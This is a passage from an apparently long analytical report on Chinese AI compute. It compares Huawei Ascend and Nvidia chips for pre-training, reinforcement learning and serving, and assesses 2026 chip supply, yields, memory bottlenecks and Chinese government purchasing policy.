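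The choice of number format, by contrast, may exaggerate the GB300's advantage. Five days on GB300s implies about 1,100 useful TFLOPS per chip, a quarter of the chip's 8-bit peak or half of its 16-bit peak. The tenfold gap is therefore a gap of about 4.5 times in peak 16-bit speed, multiplied by a further factor of about two. That further factor may arise because Nvidia clusters waste less time, or because the GB300s do much of their work in FP8 while the Ascends use 16-bit numbers. The Ascend 950DT also supports FP8. If it trained mostly in FP8 at the same utilization, the run would take 24 to 31 days, and a GB300 would do the work of five or six Ascends.

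Nvidia's measurement suggests a similar range. At 30% utilization in FP8, a 950DT would sustain 240 to 310 TFLOPS, and the 1,648 TFLOPS Nvidia measured for the GB200 is five to seven times as much. The newsletter says GB300 systems train up to 60% faster than GB200 systems, which could raise the ratio to between eight and eleven. However, Nvidia's figure comes from a tuned benchmark, and nobody has published a comparable result for the 950DT.

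Eight to ten is a reasonable estimate for now, but part of the gap could close without a new chip. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and improved hardware utilization 1.5 times, though Cunningham points out that it gave no starting point for either claim. Nvidia's software is improving too, and the company raised its result by 51% on the same hardware between consecutive benchmark submissions.

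The lab with 4,000 Blackwells and 16,000 Ascends would gain less from splitting the work if the gap in training were smaller. If five Ascends matched a Blackwell at training instead of nine, the gain from each Blackwell moved from serving to training would fall from 0.64 of a Blackwell to 0.36. The lab would still do better to serve on Ascends.

Cunningham thinks the final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, with the rest going to experiments with designs and data, smaller trial models and post-training. At a fifth, a K3-sized programme would need over 12 million Ascend-days, or about eight months on 50,000 chips. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support such a programme.

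### Joining different vendors' chips in one run

Using both kinds of chips in one training run is difficult because each step ends only when the last chip finishes. To keep faster chips from waiting for slower ones, a lab would have to give each chip an amount of work that takes the same time, and that work may not fit in the chip's memory.

Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) tested this in *MemX* with chips from two unnamed vendors. Vendor X's chip had a peak of about 300 TFLOPS and 32 GB of memory, and vendor Y's had about 256 TFLOPS and 64 GB. They split the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, a small model, between X's chips and Y's. Data passes through the layers in order.

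| Layers on X and Y | Reason for the division | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 11 | Matches their measured speeds | X runs out of memory |
| 8 and 24 | Matches their memory | 55 TFLOPS |
| X alone | | 70 TFLOPS |
| Y alone | | 86 TFLOPS |

When the researchers divided the layers by memory, X finished its eight layers in 41% of the time Y needed for its 24, then sat idle until Y finished. The mixed cluster was slower than either vendor's chips alone, and Meng and colleagues calculate that it achieved only 35% of the two vendors' combined 156 TFLOPS.

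Waiting for the slower chip can't explain all of that loss. By the reported figures, a pipeline running at Y's pace should reach about 115 TFLOPS. Passing data between the vendors' chips may have wasted the rest. Alternatively, the 55 TFLOPS may be an average per chip, in which case the pair achieved about 110 and lost 30% rather than 65%.

Software can find better ways to divide the work. MemX lets chips that are short of memory discard more intermediate results and recalculate them, while chips with memory to spare keep theirs. It searched 31,240 arrangements in 26.5 seconds. But Meng and colleagues tested it on clusters of only about 20 GPUs and simulated larger ones, so how much it would help a run with thousands of chips is uncertain.

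Even if the work were divided perfectly, the chips would still differ in software, links and number formats. Because they round differently, copies of the same parameters could slowly diverge unless the software kept correcting them. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several vendors' chips. Chinese platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink give each kind of chip a separate job instead.

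Changing vendors between stages is much simpler because the lab only has to copy the weights. DeepSeek seems to have done this with V4. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes the model's post-training on Ascends.

### The next flagship models

DeepSeek is preparing to try again. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cites an October 2026 report by The Information that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek intended to start training on the Ascend 950DT as early as the end of the year. UDN reported that this training would be pre-training, that tests were still under way, and that Liang Wenfeng had told investors that training the next generation on Chinese chips was among the company's highest priorities.

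In November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited industry sources saying the model would be V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the Ascend 950 as the planned "core training hardware". Nobody has reported a finished training run, though AFP later reported that DeepSeek was already training on Huawei chips, which may mean that the run has begun or may refer to the tests.

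DeepSeek has better tools than it had for R2, including chips with FP8 and faster links, and its own Ascend training kernels. Exame cautions that tests of individual components, some of them on a hand-tuned experimental setup, don't establish how fast a whole model will train. TecnoAndroid similarly notes that December's gains in decode did not improve the chip's raw arithmetic performance. DeepSeek would also need more chips. On Cunningham's 49-day assumptions, its reported 16,000 Ascends would take about five months to train a model of K3's size, even if none were used to serve users.

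Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, and TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports the same. The model is probably Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5. Alibaba plans to scale those versions to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, three to six times as many as LongCat 2.0, according to *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026).

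If T-Head's chips do all the pre-training for a model of that size, the run will be the largest known on Chinese hardware. But Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) also paraphrases Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying that domestic computing would "gradually" take on the group's training and inference, which suggests a slower transition. T-Head's next two chips, the V900 and J900, won't enter mass production until 2027, so any large run now under way presumably uses the M890.

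Alibaba didn't publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it promised to make smaller versions available, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. If it keeps the next flagship's weights private too, outsiders won't be able to search them for signs that the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

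## Reinforcement learning and other work between training and inference

So far, the lab with 4,000 Blackwells and 16,000 Ascends has done only training and serving. Real labs also do a lot of work that belongs partly to each, above all reinforcement learning.

### One round of reinforcement learning

To improve a model's programming, a lab can start each round of reinforcement learning by having the model write several answers to each problem in a batch. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers a round. On some tasks the model can also run its program, read the error message and try again, up to 12 times in the paper's tests. All of this is inference, which separate machines can do independently.

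The lab then scores the answers. A program can run the code against a set of tests, which needs only ordinary processors, not accelerators. If no such check exists, another model can grade the answers, which requires more inference.

The lab trains the model only after scoring its answers. The chips run each answer through the model forwards and backwards, as in pre-training, and adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely. In a common method called GRPO, an answer's weight in the update is its own score minus the average score of the other answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers pass the tests and score 1 while the rest score 0, a passing answer has a weight of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and a failing one 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. The update therefore raises the probability of the tokens in passing answers and lowers it for those in failing ones. The chips have to work in sync during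 this step and pool their corrections. The lab then copies the new parameters to the machines that write answers, and the next round begins.

By the rule of thumb for pre-training, learning from a token takes six operations per active parameter, and generating it takes two. Generating still takes longer because it is limited by memory bandwidth. If the chips reach 3% of their peak speed while generating and 30% while learning, each token takes 2 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 67 units of time to generate and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 to learn from, so generating takes up 77% of the time. These utilization figures are illustrative but plausible. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning as a whole, or 1% to 10% in their appendix, and 15% to 35% for pre-training.

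### Two pools of chips

A lab can split reinforcement learning between two pools of chips that run at the same time. One pool continuously writes answers and sends them to the other, which updates the model and sends back new parameters. The answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, but a short delay seems to do little harm. When Li and colleagues let the answers lag by one round, a small model learned about as well over 30 rounds as it did with no lag.

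The two pools don't need a fast link. If a round produces 8,192 answers averaging 10,000 tokens, and each token takes eight bytes for its ID and probability, the answers total about 655 MB. Li and colleagues joined their clusters with a 20-gigabit link, which could carry that in a quarter of a second. Sending the parameters back takes longer, about 26 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format and four and a half minutes for a 671 GB model like DeepSeek V3. Those delays are tolerable once a round but wouldn't be at every step of pre-training.

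*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) measured what a lab gains by matching each pool of chips to its task. It compared three clusters of Nvidia chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster, which used H20s to generate tokens and H800s to train, finished the work 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the others. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.7 times as many tokens as the H800, while the H800 trained on 3.1 times as many as the H20.

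Yan and colleagues assumed rents of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, which implies that one H20 generates text about 95% as fast as an H800 but trains only about 11% as fast. Under the earlier formula for comparative advantage, a lab therefore gains about 0.88 of an H800's training capacity for each H800 it moves from generating text to training. By these figures, the H20s that Moonshot uses to serve Kimi K3 would be very good at generating answers for reinforcement learning.

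Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese AI lab StepFun, tried the same idea across vendors. They generated answers on Huawei's Ascend A910X, the BI-V150 from the Chinese chip company Iluvatar, and Nvidia's H800, but did all the training on H800s. The last two rows of the table show each chip's speed divided by its hourly cost.

| | Iluvatar BI-V150 | Ascend A910X | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
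| 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.80 | 1.94 | 3.35 |
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| TFLOPS per dollar an hour | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| TB/s per dollar an hour | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Per dollar, the Chinese chips provide slightly less computing power than the H800 but 1.7 to 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth, which is what generating text depends on.

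The chips suited different work even within text generation. The H800 was best at long conversations, which have large KV caches, so Li and colleagues wrote a scheduler that moves long answers to the H800s and gives short ones to the cheaper chips. On mixed pools, it raised output by up to 48% over the best existing method and cut the time taken by the slowest 5% of answers by up to 64%. A pool of 16 Ascends and 16 Iluvatar chips, with no H800s, generated the most tokens per dollar. One vendor's chips can't use a KV cache from another's, so when an answer moves between vendors, the new chip has to process the whole text again. These tests used a model with only 8 billion parameters, far smaller than flagship models.

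### Learning from another chip's answers

When a lab generates answers for reinforcement learning on one vendor's chips and trains the model on another's, rounding differences between the chips slightly change each token's probability. These differences are harmless for most customers of a finished model, but they can make the learning step go wrong because it assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers.

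The table shows a problem with three possible answers, one right and two wrong. It exaggerates the disagreement between the chips to make the effect visible. The "push" on an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score, which is 0.4 on both chips.

| Answer | Score | Probability on the training chip | Probability on the writing chip | Correct push | Push the model gets |
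|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 40% | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| B | 0 | 30% | 50% | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| C | 0 | 30% | 10% | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The model on the training chip would give wrong answer C 30% of the time, but the chip generating the answers rarely produces it, so the update discourages it only a third as strongly as it should.

The usual remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each answer's push by the answer's probability on the training chip divided by its probability on the writing chip. Answer B gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and answer C gets 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, which brings both pushes to the correct −0.12.

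Real answers are thousands of tokens long, and small differences multiply. If the training chip gives every token a probability 0.1% lower than the writing chip does, a 1,000-token answer comes out only 37% as likely, and a 10,000-token answer about 22,000 times less likely. Differences usually go in both directions and partly cancel out, but a few answers can still get huge weights and dominate the update. Labs therefore cap the weights or throw out answers whose weights are too large. Capping makes training more stable but brings back some of the error. With a cap of 2, for example, answer C would get a push of −0.08 instead of −0.12.

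Labs that use only Nvidia chips have this problem too, because they usually generate answers with one program and train with another. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system of this kind, the two programs give different results even for an answer that the current version of the model has just written. Mixing vendors makes the problem worse. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks the causes and puts two separately written sets of code, each with its own hidden bugs, among the worst. A loop that runs on both CUDA and CANN uses two such sets of code. *AIS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with answers generated at low precision, also lists differing hardware among the causes. A fault like the one that made Yu's image model give wrong answers without an error message would be especially damaging here, because the model would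 learn from those answers.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace much of the mismatch to the coarse rounding of the BF16 format. After 1, the next number BF16 can store is about 1.0078, while in FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. They had a small model answer competition mathematics questions, then recalculated the probabilities of its answers with the training software. The recalculated probabilities matched the originals much more closely in FP16, and training became more stable. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, but software can compensate by scaling small values up and back down.

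Qi and colleagues compared different programs on GPUs, so they didn't test whether FP16 would also close the gap between vendors. Finer rounding ought to reduce that gap whatever its cause. It is less likely to be enough for mixture-of-experts models, in which a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert and make the calculations diverge much more. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that better precision doesn't guarantee that tokens go to the same experts in training and inference. The chips that generate text can record which experts were used so that the training chips use the same ones, but every serving program in the loop then has to keep such a record.

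The corrections also take up time on the better chips. The methods that Qi and colleagues criticise run each answer through the model one more time to recalculate its probabilities. An ordinary update consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much computation, so the extra forward pass increases the work by a third. In a mixed loop, the Nvidia chips do this extra work. Even after the corrections, the lab has tuned the model to the probabilities on the training chips, though it may serve the model on Ascends. Qi and colleagues call this mismatch the deployment gap, and importance sampling can't remove it.

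Still, reinforcement learning can evidently tolerate a fair amount of disagreement. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that deliberately widen the gap by writing answers in a low-precision format for speed, then correct for it. A lab that wrote answers on 910Cs in INT8 and trained on Nvidia chips in a finer format would be doing something similar. The survey cautions that good results in the cases tried so far don't prove that a correction is mathematically sound.

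There is little direct evidence on mixed vendors. *HetRL* (2025) describes a system for reinforcement learning on mixed chips, but its developers tested it on three Nvidia GPUs and left the effect of rounding differences to future work. Li and colleagues used chips from three vendors, but they probably ran their check on learning on H800s alone, because it compared six scheduling methods, one of which they had excluded from the mixed-chip tests.

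The most encouraging result, from ordinary training, is in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant's Ling 2.0 models. The report compares a training run on Hopper chips with one on another, unnamed kind of GPU. The average difference in the model's error was within one-thousandth. But the average can be near zero even when the differences on individual tokens are larger, and those differences matter in reinforcement learning.

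### Post-training on Ascends alone

A lab can avoid the mismatch between vendors' chips by running the whole reinforcement learning loop on one vendor's chips. The experiments in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with Ascend 910B3s, which both generated the answers and updated the model. A lab that does this has to run the updates on Ascends, which are further behind in training than in inference.

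The best evidence on how well Ascends can update a very large model comes from a Shenzhen project. In June 2026, the city's government announced that a team had finished post-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters. Feng lists the team's members as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data.

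The Loop Area Institute published the details in *SLAI T-Rex* in July 2026. With a publicly available recipe, the chips reached only 11.67% utilization on V4-Pro. The team raised this 2.93-fold to 34.22%, slightly above the 30% Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE.

At first, the chips spent 52% of their time exchanging data. Most of this traffic came from splitting calculations within layers and passing data between groups of layers. Only about 15% came from sending tokens to experts, which the 910C's fast links handled well. The team split the attention layers among fewer chips and ran other calculations during the remaining exchanges.

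V4's new attention method was the other main obstacle. Its kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, and the slowest was the one for the backward pass, which spent most of its time moving data and left the arithmetic units largely idle. Inference has no backward pass, so moving a model's training to Ascends requires writing more kernels than moving only its inference. The institute built an AI agent to rewrite such kernels, and the agent made the backward-pass kernel 1.2 times as fast. Merging long chains of tiny operations brought larger gains, and one chain ran 8.9 times as fast afterwards.

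To test reliability, the team fine-tuned the smaller V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 devices, and the run finished without a failed step. Each step covered 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run processed at most 840 million tokens. Meituan used about 40,000 times as many to pre-train LongCat 2.0. (*SLAI T-Rex* gives each device 64 GB of memory, half that of a complete 910C, so it apparently counts each of the chip's two dies separately. If the Shenzhen government counted in the same way, its 1,000 chips are about 500 complete ones.)

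Descriptions of the project have sometimes overstated it. To improve V4 at planning problems such as scheduling and deliveries, the team trained the model to predict the next token in a small collection of specialised documents, which it calls continued pre-training, and then fine-tuned the model on worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four tests of these problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team didn't do any reinforcement learning, which *SLAI T-Rex* lists as future work.

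None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. The team started from DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone can download and train further on any suitable chip. DePue's analysis of the same weights suggests that pre-training began on Blackwells. The institutions Feng lists don't include DeepSeek, so the project doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for its own post-training either. The main evidence on that is still Huawei's statement in April that its chips did some of V4's training.

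### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Other parts of model development also consist largely of inference. To make synthetic data, a lab has a model write examples for later training. The Shenzhen institute's continued pre-training included such documents. Its software generated and solved a planning problem, and a model rewrote the problem as a business scenario. A model then derived a mathematical description and a program from the scenario, and the institute kept the example only if the program reached the original solution. The models' steps are inference, and the solving runs on ordinary software.

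When a lab distills one of its own models, the large model writes answers and a smaller one learns from them. Writing the answers is inference, and learning from them is training, though on a smaller scale. Evaluation, in which the lab runs a model on tests to see whether it has improved, involves no training.

Generating text for another model to learn from is easier to move between vendors than reinforcement learning is. The model being trained needs only the text, so it doesn't matter which chip generated it or what probabilities that chip gave each token. The exception is distillation in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one's probabilities. Rounding differences between chips affect those probabilities, though they may do little harm.

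Nobody is waiting for the output of this work, so a lab can have each chip write hundreds of answers at once. In DeepSeek's tests with 256 users per card, 2.8 Ascends matched one B200. The lab can also run the work when customers are few. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, while demand from DeepSeek's paying customers was 3 to 10 trillion. The free chatbot uses some of the remaining capacity, but a good deal may be left for evaluation and synthetic data.

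Post-training can also improve a model a lot. The V4-Flash that DeepSeek released at the end of July had the same design and size as the April preview and differed only in its additional post-training. DeepSeek says the new version substantially outperformed the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several programming and agent tests.

### How labs divide their computing

How much domestic chips can contribute depends on how much of a lab's computing is some form of inference. No lab publishes a full breakdown, but Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development spending that goes to final training runs, using press reports for OpenAI and Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai.

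| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include post-training, so pre-training alone would be a smaller share. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, and without its video models the share would be about 12%. The figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

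OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. That was about a quarter of its total computing spending if research and development took $5 billion. By 2025, spending on inference and on research and development was roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about 10% of research and development, they accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's computing that year.

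Much of the other 95% goes to experiments, which are mostly small training runs. Ascends could handle these more easily than a flagship's pre-training, but would still be slow at the arithmetic. Nobody has published how much of the research budget goes to experiments and how much to generating answers and synthetic data. Chinese labs may also divide their computing differently from OpenAI, since they have fewer chips.

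The lab with 4,000 Blackwells shows how much that unknown share matters. At 3.2 Ascends to a Blackwell, it needs 12,800 of its 16,000 Ascends to serve its users, which leaves 3,200. The table shows how much more development the lab could do than with Blackwells alone if it ran all the inference in that work on Ascends and the rest on Blackwells. It also shows how many Ascends this would take beyond those serving users.

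| Inference as a share of development work | Development, compared with Blackwells alone | Additional Ascends needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1,400 |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 3,200 |
| 50% | 2 times | 12,800 |
| 75% | 4 times | 38,400 |

At a share of 20%, the lab's 3,200 spare Ascends are just enough, and they increase its development work by a quarter. If the lab used them for pre-training instead, where nine match one Blackwell, they would add only about 9%. The earlier example, which covered only serving and pre-training, therefore understated the value of extra Ascends. Once Ascends handle all the serving, each additional one is still worth nearly a third of a Blackwell, as long as the lab has answers for it to generate.

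If reinforcement learning keeps growing, export controls on the best chips will affect a smaller share of the work, and the total number of chips will matter more. A lab whose development work was half inference would need 25,600 Ascends, including those serving its users, to keep 4,000 Blackwells busy with training, compared with the 16,000 Ascends that DeepSeek was reportedly allocated.

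## Whether there are enough Chinese chips

How much a lab gains from running its models on Chinese chips depends on how many it can buy, and other Chinese AI companies want them too.

### Output in 2026

The market research firm IDC has the fullest count of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which Baptista and Pan summarise for Reuters in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The table's figures for the smaller companies are calculated from their shares of the 2.008 million total.

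| Maker | Accelerators shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 380,000 | 19% |

Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled from a little over 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Cambricon's six-month total is already about 70% of the 142,000 that Cunningham estimated for all of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell 44%.

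The five Chinese companies in the table together had 47% of the market. IDC tracked six more Chinese chipmakers, and if they made up even a small part of "others", the total Chinese share would be more than half. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

Company executives describe the market differently. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu thought in September that Ascend's share was probably larger than Nvidia's, but gave no data. IDC's count is the better guide because Huang wants Washington to relax its rules and Xu is selling Ascends, though IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether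 they included smuggled Blackwells.

### Units and computing power

If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will ship about 1.14 million for the year. The total could be somewhat higher, since Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of the new 950PR in 2026 and expected to ship most of them after June. The table converts 1.14 million Ascends into Blackwells using the ratios for serving and training.

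| Work the Ascends do | Ascends per Blackwell | Equivalent in Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, by DeepSeek's test curves | 3.2 | 358,000 |
| Serving, by Liang's rule | 4 | 286,000 |
| Training | 9 | 127,000 |

The same year's output is worth nearly three times as much for serving models as for training them. But the serving figures are probably too high, because they assume that every chip performs like a 950DT running one of DeepSeek's own models. Most of the chips Huawei shipped before July must have been older 910s, and the 950PR is built for prefill rather than decode.

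Nvidia's total is just as hard to interpret. In the measurements Yan and colleagues used, an H20 trains only about 11% as fast as an H800, so 678,000 H20s would do the training work of about 75,000 H800s. If many of Nvidia's shipments were H20s, China gained much less training capacity from them than it would have from the same number of H800s.

### Wafers, yields and lower grades

Huawei used to get many of its logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan, so its earlier output was less domestic than it looked. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry.

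SMIC makes the 950PR without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, and fewer of its dies work. A simple model shows how much the size of the die matters. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

share = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so the table assumes 0.3 per cm².

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
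|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share without a defect | 14% | 30% |
| Good dies per wafer | 11 | 43 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 5 | about 22 |

On these assumptions, Huawei gets four times as many chips from each wafer by shrinking the die by 40%.

Foundries can also save some faulty dies. If a defect hits one of a die's many cores, the maker can switch off that core and sell the chip as a slower grade. This is probably why the 950DT comes with 28, 32 or 36 matrix cores. The slowest version has 78% as many cores as the fastest, but IDC would count each as one chip.

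Memory also comes in grades. TrendForce's figures for the memory size and bandwidth of the 950PR on the Atlas 350 card are exactly seven-eighths of those Tom's Hardware reported from Huawei's original announcement, as one would expect if Huawei had switched off one of eight equal sections. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs a third less memory than the 144 GB version, so the same memory supply is enough for 50% more chips.

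Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated it at 60,000 wafers a month for 7-nanometre and finer processes in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware describes a plan for a fivefold increase to 100,000 over two years, which implies a starting capacity of 20,000.

Even the lower figure, 20,000 wafers a month, looks like enough for Huawei. At 22 chips a wafer, 1.14 million Ascend 950s would take about 53,000 wafers, or less than three months of output. Real yields could be several times worse, and SMIC makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on the same lines. Still, a wafer shortage alone doesn't seem to explain why Huawei can't fill its orders. SemiAnalysis reached a similar view, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

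### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is the more likely bottleneck. No Chinese company yet makes it in volume, Downing writes in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026). CXMT, China's leading memory chipmaker, had planned to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but by April it had managed only short trial runs, according to Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* (2026). By September it had begun small-scale production of the faster HBM3E and planned a large expansion in 2027, TrendForce reports. Cambricon and T-Head were testing the memory for their own chips.

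Huawei says it designs the 950 series' memory itself but hasn't disclosed who makes it, so outsiders can't estimate how many 950DTs Huawei will be able to build. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in Freedom Bunker (2026) think Huawei's design might ease the shortage, but say its yields and mass production are unproven.

Huawei also needs factories that can package the memory with the logic dies, and US rules keep it from using TSMC's. JCET, a Chinese packaging company, showed an HBM3E design in 2026 that moves 960 GB a second per stack. A 950DT would need four or five such stacks, so half a million 950DTs would need over two million. Telepolis says the Chinese designs look good on paper, but the factories to mass-produce them don't exist yet.

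Huawei's account is consistent with a memory shortage. In September, Xu said the supply of 950PRs was "not very big" and that systems with the 950DT, which needs the better memory, were still in testing (Huawei (2026)). He told reporters Huawei couldn't even meet Chinese demand and so had no plans for large-scale sales abroad.

### What a token total measures

Demand is harder to measure than supply. The usual measure is the number of tokens that models process each day, which exceeded 500 trillion in China by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). DeepSeek said in November that its agent program, Harness, alone used about 92 trillion tokens a day. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* reports that Harness had 1.54 million daily users, which averages about 60 million tokens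 per user each day.

Most of those tokens need hardly any arithmetic, because agents keep resending text that is already in the KV cache. According to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), input made up 98.6% of the tokens for V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Of that input, 98.6% came from the cache, and customers paid about a thirtieth of the list price for their input.

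If Harness runs on V4.1-Flash with the same mix, the speeds in DeepSeek's data determine how many Ascend 950DTs it needs, assuming the chips run at full speed all day.

| Kind of token | Trillions a day | Tokens a second per Ascend | Ascends needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 89.4 | no prefill needed | |
| New input | 1.3 | 26,030 | about 560 |
| Output | 1.3 | 8,300 | about 1,800 |

About 2,400 Ascend chips would be enough to process the 92 trillion tokens. If the cache held only 56.3% of the input, as it did when DeepSeek served V3 on H800s, the same tokens would need about 19,400 chips.

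Caching has greatly inflated the token totals. On one day in early 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input and 168 billion output tokens on about 1,800 H800s, according to a disclosure reported by The Decoder. Harness now handles nearly 120 times that total, or about six times as many tokens if cached input is left out.

Serving the national total of 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 13,000 Ascends at Harness's mix of tokens, or between 470,000 and 730,000 if, as Cunningham estimates, 16,000 can process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. Huawei made 572,000 accelerators in six months, so China has either far more than it needs for serving or barely enough, depending on how much of the input the operators had cached.

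The figure of 2,400 also leaves out traffic peaks, machine failures, and the chips DeepSeek needs to serve its free chatbot and larger models. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* attributes DeepSeek's November limits on free users to a lack of chips and data centres. DeepSeek had enough money, having raised about 150 billion yuan since June. At the Atlas 350's price of 111,000 yuan, that would buy 1.35 million cards, more than Huawei is likely to make in a year.

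Prices and waiting times are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4, and TrendForce reports that Huawei's older chips have also become more expensive. These price increases, Xu's remarks and the six-month waits for Chinese servers are together strong evidence that buyers want more Ascends than Huawei can supply.

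### Beijing's purchasing policy

Some of that demand comes from government pressure. In August 2025, Chinese regulators told companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips. By November, they had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. They had also barred ByteDance, which bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, from using them in its new data centres. For the ByteDance ban, Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* cites a report by The Information, which cited two employees.

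Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that Beijing at first withheld permission for the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, then planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number because chips were so scarce. Officials evidently thought Chinese suppliers couldn't meet demand, even while steering customers towards them. The plan can't have eased the shortage much, since Beijing was reportedly still holding up H200s in November.

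Local governments add to the demand. According to the Goldman note, Guangdong province aims for over 1,000 EFLOPS of 16-bit computing by 2028. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, and a 950DT does about half a PFLOPS in that format, so the target equals about two million 950DTs, though chips Guangdong already has would count towards it.

### Budgets for 2027

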